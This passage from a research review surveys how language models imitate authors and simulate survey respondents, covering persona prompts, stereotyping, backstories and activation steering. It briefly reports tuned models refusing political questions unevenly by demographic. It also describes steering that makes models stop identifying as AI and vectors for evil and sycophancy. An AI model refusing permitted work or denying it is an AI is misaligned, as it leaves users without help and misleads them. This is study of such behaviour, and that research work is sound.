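Readers saw a human excerpt and a model excerpt without knowing which was which, and chose the better one. The same trained writers acted as readers, though never of their own work, along with 516 college-educated members of the public. Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which can make preferences look stronger than they are. Among the trained writers, the fine-tuned models had an odds ratio of 8.16 for style. This compares the odds of choosing the model's excerpt (0.74 to 0.26) with the odds of choosing the human one (0.26 to 0.74), so the model won 74 per cent of the time. Converted in the same way,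 the results are:

| Share of choices won by the model | Trained writers, style | Trained writers, quality | General readers, style | General readers, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with 20 excerpts | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned on the author's books | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

The detector Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts as machine-written, but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. The two conditions differ in more than training, since the prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 50 authors. However, for all but one of the 30 authors who appeared in both, the model's writing was chosen on style more often in the fine-tuned condition, and the median increase was 34 percentage points. A more serious limitation is that each fine-tuned model wrote only one excerpt, so the second row of the table is based on 30 excerpts.

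These results show that assistant tuning does not permanently prevent a model from writing in a distinctive literary voice, because GPT-4o was already tuned as an assistant when the researchers trained it on the books. The results do not show whether the further training restored an ability the model already had or taught it a new one.

Two findings favour the view that fine-tuning restored an ability the models already had. First, the models trained on the most text did no better than those trained on the least, as one would expect if training only had to point the model to a style it could already produce. Second, clichés partly explained why the trained writers disliked prompted excerpts that a detector could spot, but fine-tuning nearly eliminated that effect. This suggests that fine-tuning removed assistant habits that had been hiding the ability.

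But even the shorter collections may have been long enough to teach an author's style from scratch. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch, each only on the books of a single author. The eight authors included Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. They held back one book by each author and measured how well every network predicted it. In all ten repetitions, the network trained on the book's own author predicted it best. They also tested the fifteenth *Oz* book, which the publisher credited to L. Frank Baum. The networks trained on Ruth Plumly Thompson predicted it better than those trained on Baum, consistent with scholars' current attribution of the book to Thompson.

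Each GPT-2 network learned from 643,041 tokens, roughly half a dozen novels. The prices that Chakrabarty and colleagues give imply about three million training tokens for their median author, though this may count several passes through the same books. A fine-tuned GPT-4o may therefore have learned much of an author's style from the books. But recognising an author is easier than writing like one, and no readers judged the GPT-2 networks' prose. GPT-4o almost certainly got its general command of English prose from pretraining.

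Fine-tuning GPT-4o on one author and then prompting it with excerpts from another could separate the two explanations. If fine-tuning on Han Kang also improved its imitations of Rushdie, the training would have removed a general obstacle. If only the Han Kang imitations improved, or the Rushdie imitations got worse, the training would mostly have taught one style. That would do little to restore persona range, because a separate model would have to be trained for each author.

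Stropkay and colleagues also retrained their networks on altered versions of the books. When they replaced all the function words with a placeholder, the networks still learned to tell 6 of the 8 authors apart from the rest. When they kept only the function words, the number fell to 5, and when they kept only each word's part of speech, it fell to 3. An author's style therefore seems to depend on vocabulary as well as grammar, which makes style hard to measure separately from subject.

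### What a test with a base model would need

None of the four studies that asked models to imitate particular authors tested a base model. Researchers could compare the base and tuned versions of any model whose developers have published both. The main difficulty is giving both versions the same task. The prompt for the base model could be a document in which each of the author's texts follows a short summary of its content. The document would end with a new summary, and the model would write the text to go with it. The tuned version should receive both this document and an ordinary request, so that researchers can separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the prompt.

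Tests should vary the number of samples from none to dozens to distinguish a sharpened prior from broken conditioning. They should also run both versions at several temperatures, since a setting that suits one may not suit the other.

The verification program should compare each imitation with a text by the imitated author on another topic, so that subject matter doesn't decide the result. The author's own writing should also go through every test, because even real authors fail some of them.

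The test also needs a guard against memorised passages, because a base model that is reciting could look like a good imitator. Gemini copied from the samples in its prompt, so searching those samples was enough to detect the copying. That search would miss text a model reproduced from its pretraining data. For famous authors, researchers would have to search the complete works for long runs of shared words, and allow for phrases the author habitually reuses.

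Chakrabarty and colleagues took some precautions of this kind. They fine-tuned the models without the passage that the human writers had imitated, and they report that no generated excerpt repeated the training books verbatim. They also measured the overlap between each model's excerpt and the original using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. The scores were between 0.16 and 0.23. In the study by Wang and colleagues, texts that models wrote from a summary scored 0.19 to 0.26 against the originals, so shared content alone can produce this much overlap. But ROUGE-L is insensitive to short borrowings. In a 450-word excerpt, copying one memorable ten-word phrase would raise the score by only about 0.02.

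The safest test material is writing that cannot be in the model's training data, such as unpublished work or texts written after the training cutoff. The Enron emails and the blog collection have been public for about two decades, so many models may have been trained on them. Researchers could also test old and new texts by the same living author. If a base model beat its tuned version on the old texts but not on the new ones, its advantage would probably come from memorization.

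## Persona prompts and the slide into stereotype

A model can imitate a novelist from their books, but for most of the people researchers simulate, it gets only a line of description. In persona prompting, a user lists a person's traits, such as age, race, job or politics, and asks a model to answer as that person. Designers use this method to try products on imaginary customers, and social scientists use it to get survey answers without recruiting anyone.

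In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) helped establish the method in political science. They gave GPT-3 the social and demographic details of thousands of real participants in US surveys, had it answer as those people, and called the results "silicon samples". They claimed that GPT-3 had "algorithmic fidelity", meaning that with the right details it reproduced the spread of opinions within many subgroups. Their GPT-3 was a base model, but many later researchers have given similar descriptions to tuned models, which are easier to instruct.

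The traits usually come in one of three forms, all of which contain the same few facts: a short questionnaire with the answers already filled in ("What is your political affiliation?" "Republican"), a first-person sketch ("I am a Republican") or a second-person one ("You are a Republican").

### What a few traits leave open

The description "a 35-year-old Hispanic woman" fits many people, so a good simulator's answers to a question should vary from run to run about as much as those women's answers do. If 60 per cent of them support a policy, about 60 of every 100 simulated answers should support it. If a tuned model always gives the most probable answer, all 100 will support it. Each answer is typical of the group, but together they leave out the 40 per cent who disagree.

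A model can also fill the gap with whatever sets the group apart. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 per cent of nonbinary people mention their gender in an online comment about laptops, compared with 1 per cent of other people. A mention is then a strong sign of who is writing, although 88 per cent of the group's comments lack one. Post-training rewards answers that visibly follow the instruction, and the easiest way to do that is to mention gender in every comment. The result is a caricature that exaggerates the few traits in the prompt and drops the ordinary variety.

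Post-training may not be the only cause. People seldom mention their race or eyesight before giving an opinion on laptops. Texts that do begin this way are often about the writer's identity, so a base model may also focus on identity when given a persona prompt.

### Scoring caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, measure caricature with two scores. Individuation is how easily a program can tell the persona's answers from those of an unspecified "person". Exaggeration is how much the answers focus on what is typical of the persona in general rather than on the topic. Answers count as caricature only if they show both, because individuation alone may reflect real differences in views between groups.

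Their main test gave GPT-4 the prompt "A [persona] posted the following comment on [topic] to an online forum:" and collected 100 comments for each pairing of persona and topic. GPT-4 also wrote comments on the topic by a plain "person", and comments by the persona with no topic given. To measure individuation, the team trained a classifier on 80 per cent of the comments and tested whether it could tell the persona's comments from the plain person's in the remaining 20 per cent, where guessing would be right half the time.

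To measure exaggeration, they found the words that distinguish comments prompted with only a persona from comments prompted with only a topic. They converted these words into embeddings and subtracted the average for the topic words from the average for the persona words, which gave a direction running from topic to persona. They then measured how closely each set of comments aligned with this direction and rescaled the result so that 0 matches the plain person's comments and 1 matches the persona's comments on no particular topic. For example, if the plain person's comments scored −0.10, the persona's comments on no particular topic 0.30, and the persona's comments on laptops 0.20, the exaggeration score would be (0.20 + 0.10) / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75.

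The classifier distinguished every persona from the default at better than chance, though "man" and "woman" were the hardest. In the forum setting, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas were the most exaggerated. In an interview format with questions from opinion surveys, the 80-year-old persona was also among the most exaggerated. On the topic of computers and electronics, the default persona wrote about electronics, while the nonbinary persona wrote about identity and activism.

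General topics such as health or relationships produced more caricature than specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving. In a test of health topics at five levels of detail, exaggeration fell as the topic became narrower. This fits the idea that the model fills a gap with the persona's stock material, because a narrow question leaves less room for it.

The scores can miss stereotypes. GPT-4's simulated women had low exaggeration scores, yet one of them, given no topic, wrote happily about her new vacuum cleaner. The study also had no human participants, so the scores measure how far GPT-4's personas lean towards its own generic picture of a group, but not how much that picture differs from real people in the group.

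### Setting the personas beside real people

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared models' answers under persona prompts with people's answers. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four tuned models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B) received the instruction "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America" and answered the same questions 100 times per identity.

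The researchers first tested whether a model's answers were closer to the group's own answers or to the outsiders' imitations. When the question was what it is like to be a member of the group, four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The model was significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On two political questions, it was significantly closer to the outsiders in 15 of 48 comparisons for White people, 27 for people with impaired vision and 32 for nonbinary people. When prompted to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see the images of crowds at the border.

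They attribute this misportrayal to pretraining text, where writers rarely state their identity and mentions of a group often come from outsiders. That would explain the odd result for White people, who seldom mention that they are White, though other people do. The effect disappeared when the models judged whether messages were offensive, because the persona made little difference to their answers in that task.

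The study also found flattening, meaning that on nearly every measure the answers of all four models varied less than those of real members of the group. The models tended to describe being nonbinary as the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, while one participant wrote about using both "he" and "they". On a five-point scale, a set of 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three points. This measure may overstate the gap, because the human participants placed their own answers on the scale and GPT-3.5 placed the models'.

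Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also blame pretraining for flattening, arguing that its loss rewards more likely text and so discourages varied answers. That argument is weak, because the same loss penalises a model for overstating how common the majority answer is. Post-training is a more likely cause, and the researchers themselves suggest it for the two GPT models.

They included Wizard Vicuna Uncensored to show that the problems also occur in a model whose developers had removed moralising answers from its training data. The model was still tuned to follow instructions, so the result shows only that flattening doesn't require safety training. Their explanation for misportrayal is more convincing, and it should apply to base models too.

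### Base and tuned models as respondents

In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) tested how well the base and assistant-tuned versions of six open models could take on a persona and give its opinions. They conclude that neither version is always better for simulating survey respondents and advise researchers to run a small test before choosing.

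Earlier work shows why it is difficult to choose between a base model and a tuned one for simulating people. Post-training makes a model more willing to take on an assigned role, but reinforcement learning from human feedback also makes its output less varied. A base model's probabilities more closely match the text it learned from, including the prejudice in it. A political scientist may need that prejudice, but a company would not want it in a chatbot. Tuned models also refuse some questions or add a moral lecture. GPT-4's refusal rate on political topics changes with the demographic details in the prompt, and even with the sports team the simulated person supports, so a survey could lose more answers from one group than from another.

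Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for base models in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*. They directly compare base and tuned models only on perplexity on Reddit comments, which was typically 50 to 100 per cent higher for tuned models. They also argue that tuning weakens unpleasant traits in particular, and call this the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town where all the children are above average. If they are right, a simulated population of tuned models would have too few people who are bitter, careless or in trouble.

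The rest of the study used only base models, which played two games from behavioural economics. In the Dictator Game, a participant divides $10 with a stranger, knowing only the stranger's party. In the Trust Game, the experimenters triple whatever the participant sends, and the stranger decides how much to give back. Real Democrats and Republicans send more to their own side. The difference was about 65 cents for both parties in a 2014 experiment and about $2.40 in a 2019 one.

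With a filled-in questionnaire as the persona, the three base models usually understated this favouritism, showing a smaller difference than humans did in 19 of 24 comparisons. For Republicans in the 2014 experiment, the models' difference was between 15 and 26 cents. A short list of traits therefore does not always produce a caricature, and the base models' results suggest that tuning contributed to the exaggeration in GPT-4's comments. However, the games and the comments are very different tasks, and the study did not give the same questionnaire to a tuned model.

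### Where tuned models do well

Tuned models can predict the average result of an experiment even if their simulated people are too alike. Lyman and colleagues cite a project in which simulated samples from GPT-4 correlated at 0.85 with human results across 476 experimental treatments. An average doesn't measure spread, so if half the real participants choose 2 on a five-point scale and half choose 4, a model that always chooses 3 matches the average exactly without matching any participant's answer.

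There is also evidence that tuned models keep personas distinct. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran simulated social networks in which five open-weight tuned models posted and commented as 43 personas. Each persona had a name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts. A classifier given only the words of a new post or comment identified the persona 32.6 per cent of the time, against 2.3 per cent by chance. The rate was about 9 times chance for Qwen3 32B and 22 times for Gemma 4 31B, so the personas affected what the models wrote.

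The same kind of classifier identified the underlying model 92 per cent of the time. When the researchers averaged the posts for each pairing of model and persona, the closest match to each average was nearly always the same model playing a different persona. GLM-4 favoured "resonates deeply" and "beautifully captures" whichever persona it was playing. Gemma tied with gpt-oss as the easiest model to recognise and was also the best at keeping its personas distinct, so a model can have a strong style of its own and still play recognisable characters.

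Subject matter probably helped the classifier identify the personas, as it did in the studies of journalists. One persona, for instance, is an analyst of the "agent economy". The personas were also AI agents from Moltbook, a social platform for such agents, and it may be easier for a tuned model to sound like an AI agent than like a night porter.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPersonaBench*, tested whether current models act on a persona's traits, not just talk about them. Each model received a profile with hundreds of details and then an everyday task that never mentioned the trait under test. For example, a model with a vegan persona might have to order a meal, and a program checked whether every dish was free of animal products. The 2,460 tasks covered 867 traits and four settings: a questionnaire, a chat, a website and a desktop application.

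Gemini 3.8 Flash acted in line with the profile in 84.7 per cent of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 in 82.9 and GPT-6 Astra in 82.1. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the lowest of the 20 systems, did so in 50.5. These are good results for a single detail among hundreds, and they are evidence against the idea that tuned models ignore the persona in the prompt.

Fifteen of the 20 systems did worst in chat, where another speaker pressed the persona to act out of character, for example by suggesting just one night of salmon. Claude Opus 5 passed 85.1 per cent of the questionnaires but only 61.7 per cent of the chats, so a persona that answers a survey correctly may still act out of character elsewhere. Of 140 scenarios that appeared in all four settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 80 to 89 per cent in each setting but only 64.3 per cent in all four. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 37.9 per cent in all four.

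*AgentPersonaBench* tests the traits stated in the prompt, whereas caricature concerns what the prompt leaves out. A model playing a vegan who talks about nothing but veganism would pass every food task, as would a model that played a thousand vegans identically. High scores are therefore compatible with the flattening that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found, although the models they tested are now three years old and newer ones may well flatten less.

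### Long first-person backstories

If underspecification causes much of the trouble, one remedy is to specify more. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) introduced Anthology, a method that replaces the list of traits with a first-person life story. The researchers gave a language model the open-ended prompt "Tell me about yourself" many times and kept the answers as backstories. They then gave each simulated person a demographic questionnaire, chose a set of people who matched the population they wanted to study, and gave them the real survey. *Anamnesis* (2026) packages these steps as an open-source platform.

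A backstory gives a model connected facts, such as where someone grew up and what happened to their job, from which it can infer opinions that no list of traits mentions. It also shows how the person writes. Using different backstories moves some of the variety from the model into the prompts. A hundred different life stories can produce different answers even from a model that always picks the most probable one, while a hundred copies of "35-year-old Hispanic woman" would all get the same answer from that model. This added variety in the prompts should help tuned models most.

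In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) lengthened the stories by turning them into interviews. They asked base models questions from an oral history project one at a time, keeping all the earlier answers in the context. The stories averaged 2,500 tokens, and some reached 5,000. The researchers used base models because these gave more varied stories, and they report that base models also expressed a wider range of tone, moral judgment and politics when answering in character.

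Base models wander, so a tuned model checked each answer, and the base model retried any that failed. One rejected answer included a credit for a hurdy-gurdy recording. To limit its influence on the characters, the checker could reject only factual contradictions and obvious intrusions such as computer code. The team collected about 40,000 stories this way. Some contradictions still got through the similar process in the 2026 study. One of its sample Democrats is 18, was born in March 1984, finished high school in 2003 and is in the second year of college, which can't all be true.

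Kang, Moon and colleagues tested the interview backstories on questions where insiders and outsiders tend to disagree, such as whether other Democrats, or Republicans, would undermine democracy to help their party. They compared the spread of simulated and human answers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, the answers would have to move along the scale to make the two sets match. In the earlier example, where half the people choose 2, half choose 4 and the model always chooses 3, the average is correct but every answer is off by one point, so the distance is 1. In the best case, the backstories reduced this distance by 87 per cent compared with earlier methods.

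The two games give eight figures for human favouritism, one for each party in each of four experiments. The table shows how far each kind of persona was from these figures on average, in dollars or raffle tickets out of ten.

| Base model | Filled-in questionnaire | First-person sketch | Second-person sketch | Interview backstory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
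| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

Backstories cut the error by about half for Mistral Small and by two thirds or more for the others. But for all four kinds of persona, the researchers also told the model the year of the original experiment and repeated the persona's identity and party during the session. When they removed both aids from Mistral Small, the average error with backstories rose to 0.82, much higher than with the questionnaire and both aids. A long life story may obscure the one fact that matters to the game, so it seems to need a reminder.

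The models' pretraining data may also have included descriptions of these experiments. That can't explain why backstories did better than questionnaires, since the models were the same, but it could make all the methods look more accurate than they would be on a new question.

The 2019 experimenters attributed their larger figures to growing partisanship. Moon and colleagues used their simulation to mix the dates, instructions and participants of the two Dictator Game experiments, which the original experimenters couldn't do. They estimated that the later instructions had an effect of $1.18 and the later date an effect of 40 cents. The instructions are a plausible explanation because the 2019 version ended with a reminder of the stranger's party, but this remains a prediction until someone gives both sets of instructions to people in the same year.

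### Samples of the person's own speech

Describing somebody as blunt leaves out how they are blunt, but a few of their messages show it, including how long their sentences are and what they don't bother to explain. In the imitation tests by Wang, Tripto and colleagues, five samples roughly doubled Gemini's attribution scores for emails and blogs, and more samples added little. Roytburg and Ippolito's personas all included earlier posts, so the experiment can't show how much the posts contributed.

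Even a name can work as a small sample of this kind, because authors sign their texts far more often than they state their race. When Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, the answers for Black men and women often moved closer to what members of those groups had written, though not all the way. Llama 2 was an exception for Black men. Names helped less for White men and women.

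When a tuned model is given writing samples or a backstory in the chat format, it may still answer as the assistant, copying the persona's spelling but keeping the assistant's opinions.

### Several answers with probabilities

A researcher can also describe the group in the prompt, ask for five different answers its members would give, with a probability for each, and then draw answers at random in those proportions. This suits an assistant because it replaces role-play with a factual question about the group. If a tuned model has learned that a group splits 55, 30 and 15 per cent among three opinions but always gives the most common one, this approach could recover the opinions of the other 45 per cent.

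Asking the model for five answers with percentages gives it no new information about the person, so it can't correct a mistaken picture of the group. The model would still be reporting on the group from outside, which is what produced the misportrayal in 2023. The percentages may also be wrong, and all five answers may be in the assistant's prose. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson expected prompts for diversity to widen the range of answers without matching the range people give, but they did not test such a prompt.

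Raising the temperature, which makes a model pick less probable words more often, is a cruder way to get variety. When this was tested on GPT-4, its answers at a temperature of 1.2 were still less varied than people's. At 1.4 it wrote nonsense, and only the count of unusual word combinations reached the human level. Higher temperature varies the wording, but what the answers mostly lack is the variety in people's views.

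Persona prompts worked better in another experiment in the same study, where the aim was only to collect many different ideas, such as possible harms from a new app. Short invented biographies, with details like a cat named George, gave the widest coverage in three of the four models, ahead of personas based on race, gender or age. They also gave the model no group to stereotype.

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) count prompt engineering among the "heuristic" repairs, which can bring simulated answers closer to human ones but carry no formal statistical guarantee. They consider these repairs useful for exploration. In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about simulation and list richer context among the most promising directions, but for now they too recommend simulation for pilot and exploratory studies.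 A survey researcher who relies on backstories would still need real answers from some of the people being simulated, particularly for small groups, where Moon and colleagues warn that few backstories match and errors are likely to be larger.

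## Steering activations to bring out other characters

Backstories and writing samples change a model's input. Researchers who have the model's weights can also change its activations while it generates text, a technique called activation steering. Steering tests more directly whether tuning has only hidden a model's other characters, because it doesn't rely on an instruction that the model may follow in the assistant's voice.

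### Building and applying a steering vector

To build a steering vector for a pirate, researchers ask a model the same questions under two system prompts, one telling it to talk like a pirate and the other to talk plainly. They record the activations at one layer for every token of the answers, average each set, and subtract the plain average from the pirate average. Because the questions are the same, most of the effect of the subject matter cancels out. If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for the pirate and (1, 1) for plain speech, the vector v would be (2, 0).

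To steer, they add a multiple of the vector to the activation h at each token while the model writes:

h becomes h + αv.

With α = 1.5, an activation of (0.5, 4) becomes (3.5, 4). Later layers use the changed activation, so the probabilities of the next token change too. A negative α pushes the model away from the pirate character.

Steering has no effect if it is too weak and makes the model produce nonsense if it is too strong. The right strength depends on how large the model's activations are. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers with vectors for particular roles, scaled each vector to length 1 and then multiplied it by 2,000 for a Gemma model and by 200 for a Qwen model. Lu and colleagues instead set the strength relative to the average size of the activations at the chosen layer. *Beyond Prompt* (2026), which uses steering to simulate patients with cognitive impairment, describes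 tuning the strength by hand as a prerequisite for using the method.

Researchers usually choose which layer to steer by trial. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) first looked for the layer where steering changed a personality score the most. They then tested steering strengths in finer steps at that layer and discarded any setting at which the model completed fewer than 80 per cent of its tasks.

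*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) changed only which tokens' activations went into the steering vector in three tuned models, and this substantially changed how often steering worked. The best vectors came from the point where the model was about to produce or continue the behaviour.

### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated this procedure for character traits, mainly evil, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (making up facts). Given a description of a trait, a strong language model writes 40 questions, a scoring guide and five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. Twenty of the questions, each asked under all ten prompts, give 200 combinations for building the vector. The other 20 questions are for testing. An LLM judge scores how strongly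 each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100.

Chen and colleagues concentrated on suppressing unwanted traits. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same procedure to bring traits out. It built a vector for each end of the five dimensions that psychologists commonly use to describe personality. The table shows the judge's scores for six of the ten vectors.

| Trait | Unsteered | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
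|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Solitary | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |

Feng and colleagues attribute the low scores for self-interest to safety training. But developers also train models not to be careless, and carelessness was easy to bring out. Perhaps self-interest is harder to bring out because it shows mainly in what a speaker wants, while nervousness and carelessness show in almost any sentence. Jun and colleagues found a similar pattern in role-play, where models conveyed a character's personality well but his goals badly.

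These scores also reward exaggeration. An outgoing person is not outgoing in every sentence, but a judge who scores the strength of a trait has no reason to mark down a character who is. On another test, PersonalityBench, Feng and colleagues' method scored 9.60 and fine-tuning scored 9.61. If the scale stops at 10, as these figures suggest, both scores are so close to the top that the test could hardly tell the methods apart.

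In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six traits, including evil, humour and chronic helplessness, and had a judge score how coherent the answers were. Coherence fell in both directions, but sooner and more steeply when they strengthened a trait than when they suppressed it.

The steered models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5 per cent for every trait except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made their prose incoherent. A model can pick the right letter on such a test without being able to write a sensible paragraph, so a stable score is poor evidence that steering has done no harm. Perplexity didn't track the damage either, and an instruction-following test detected it late.

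Izawa and colleagues traced most of the effect to three attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) in a single layer of each model. The same heads were important for all six traits. Steering only those heads brought the traits out with much less damage to coherence, which suggests that some of the damage comes from disturbing information unrelated to the character.

### Pushing a model away from the assistant

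Steering with a trait vector strengthens or weakens one trait in a model. Lu and colleagues instead steered along the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates a model's default persona from its other roles, to see whether a model would stop acting as the assistant altogether.

The experiment used the 50 roles closest to the assistant, such as lawyer, researcher and debugger. Without steering, models typically took on these roles while still calling themselves AI. Each role had four system prompts, and each prompt was paired with five questions: who the model was, what its name was, where it came from, whether it was a large language model, and whether it was role-playing. This gave 1,000 combinations for each model at each steering strength. An LLM judge classified each answer as coming from the assistant, a human character, a nonhuman character with a name like "AccountBot", or a mystical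 voice.

For example, the researchers told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked its name. Without steering, it said it was Qwen, a language model developed by Tongyi Lab. With some steering away from the assistant, it called itself "Alex Carter, a seasoned software developer" with more than ten years of experience. With more steering, it said it was called C-17 and prayed "to the god of the code".

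All three models took on new personas more often when steered further from the assistant. Llama 3.3 70B was the most likely to leave the assistant persona, and it took on human and nonhuman personas about equally often. Gemma 2 27B mostly took on nonhuman ones. Qwen was the most likely to become human, and would invent a birthplace or a career. Under strong steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to the mystical, theatrical prose that Gemma produced as a judge. Under the most extreme steering, Qwen also shifted from human characters to similar prose.

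Danilov and colleagues produced a related shift in Gemma 3 4B by strengthening or weakening single features instead of a whole direction. Most of these features were almost inactive while the model answered as the assistant, but steering with them moved the model between the assistant and its role-play personas.

In the debugger's test, steering could make a tuned model stop claiming to be an AI without any retraining, but the test measured only who the model said it was. The judge was instructed to count any answer with a human name as a human role, regardless of how the rest read. Some steered answers still sounded like an assistant. Qwen, as a secretary named Evelyn Carter, finished with "How may I assist you this day?" As a mentor, it explained its origins with "It's not just about geography or origin—it's about becoming."

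The names also suggest limited variety. In the published examples, Qwen's debugger and secretary are both called Carter, and Gemma's psychologist is another Evelyn. Selected examples can't show how often names repeat, but counting the names across all the answers would be an easy way to check. The roles are also the ones whose work most resembles the assistant's, and getting a model to say it is a lawyer is very different from getting it to write as a night porter or a vampire.

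Steering a model away from the assistant can make a prompt more effective, though it doesn't select a particular character. In an invented example, a tuned model might give the assistant a weight of 998, a night porter 1 and a theatrical mystic 1. If steering cut the assistant's weight by a factor of 1,000 and changed nothing else, the three would be about equally likely. Adding three lines from the porter's earlier posts, 20 times likelier to come from him than from either of the others, would then raise his probability to about 91 per cent, compared with 2 per cent without steering. This would explain why the gently steered Qwen became a debugger, since the prompt still determined the role. It doesn't explain the mysticism under strong steering, which seems to override the prompt.

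### Steering towards a chosen role

A vector can also point toward a particular role. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, built vectors for six occupational roles, including a cashier, an athlete, a corporate lawyer and a law professor. The model answered the same 90 questions in each role, 15 about that role's field and 75 about the others' fields, so that the lawyer vector wouldn't simply be a vector for talking about law. They then subtracted the model's activations on the same questions without a role from its activations with one. In Qwen2.5 7B, the vectors for the lawyer and the law professor were about 50 degrees apart, so the model represented the two differently even though they share a subject.

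The researchers compared the vector with an ordinary role prompt. An answer succeeded if a judge gave it full marks for the role and found it coherent. At a temperature of 1, the success rate was 9.3 per cent for unsteered Qwen, 32.0 per cent with the vector alone, and about 35 per cent with the role prompt alone. The vector and the prompt did equally well on questions outside the role's field, but on questions within it the prompt succeeded 80.0 per cent of the time and the vector 55.6 per cent. A random vector of the same size made no reliable difference, so the vector's gain came from the role's direction.

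Adding a weak version of the vector to the role prompt worked best, raising success by 5.0 to 7.8 percentage points over the prompt alone in every setting where the answers stayed coherent enough to count. All these gains depend on one judge model's marks. One of the researchers checked 50 pairs of answers at the boundary between full and partial marks and agreed with the judge on 77.6 per cent.

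The vectors for Llama 3.1 8B were just as stable, and clearly separate from each other, but they barely changed what it wrote. A vector for speaking French, built in the same way, turned Qwen's answers into fluent French but failed on Llama, so the problem was not specific to roles. Chen and colleagues had steered the same Llama model successfully with a different kind of contrast, so the choice of contrast may explain the failure. A model can have a clear internal representation of a role that this sort of steering doesn't bring out, so a failed attempt doesn't show that the character is missing.

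Sampedro Mazon and colleagues then tested whether steering would stop a role from fading over 30 turns, and found that it did not. In Qwen, the role faded at about the same rate with the vector as with the prompt. Combining the two produced the strongest role at the start, but it ended at the same level as with the prompt alone. The vector's strength was constant throughout, so a growing transcript diluting the prompt can't be the only reason roles fade. With 18 conversations per condition, however, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

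Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, tried to make simulated users less like assistants. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's side and once from the assistant's, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Steering the model along this direction made its requests shorter and plainer. In one example about flat-pack furniture, the unsteered model asked the assistant to organise the parts and make sure everything fitted securely, while the steered model mostly just asked for help.

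The team also had the model play confused students in maths tutoring sessions, and a judge rated its similarity to the real students from 1 to 5. Steering raised the score from 2.61 to 2.73, and nearly all of the gain came from writing style. Without steering, the same model scored 3.50 when its prompt included a profile of the student and the length of the real messages, and asked it to reason first. The table shows how often messages contained each of four signs of confusion.

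| Share of messages showing | Real students | Unsteered | Strongly steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistakes | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Clarification questions | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Steering gave the simulated students nearly as many misunderstandings as real students, but it also produced far too much doubt and too many mistakes, and it left them asking twice as many questions as real students do. It made them more confused in general, without matching the ways real students are confused.

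Steering also made individual students harder to recognise. When Jeong and colleagues steered a model that already had a profile of one student's writing style, its similarity to that student fell from 3.49 to 3.20. The steering vector comes from an average over many users, so strong steering probably moves every simulated student towards the same generic user. This resembles the caricature seen with persona prompts, and a vector for "pirate" or "lawyer" could similarly make individual pirates or lawyers harder to tell apart.

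### Combining vectors

A person has many traits at once, so researchers have tried adding trait vectors together. Before each reply, Feng and colleagues had the model read a description of its character and the latest message, then choose a strength between −2 and 2 for each personality dimension. They steered with the sum of the vectors, weighted by these strengths. In one example, a food truck owner with a growing queue is invited to join a local association. The unsteered model replied that joining "sounds great" and could benefit the business. The steered model began "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" and complained of being swamped. In head-to-head comparisons across 800 such scenarios, the steered replies won up to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

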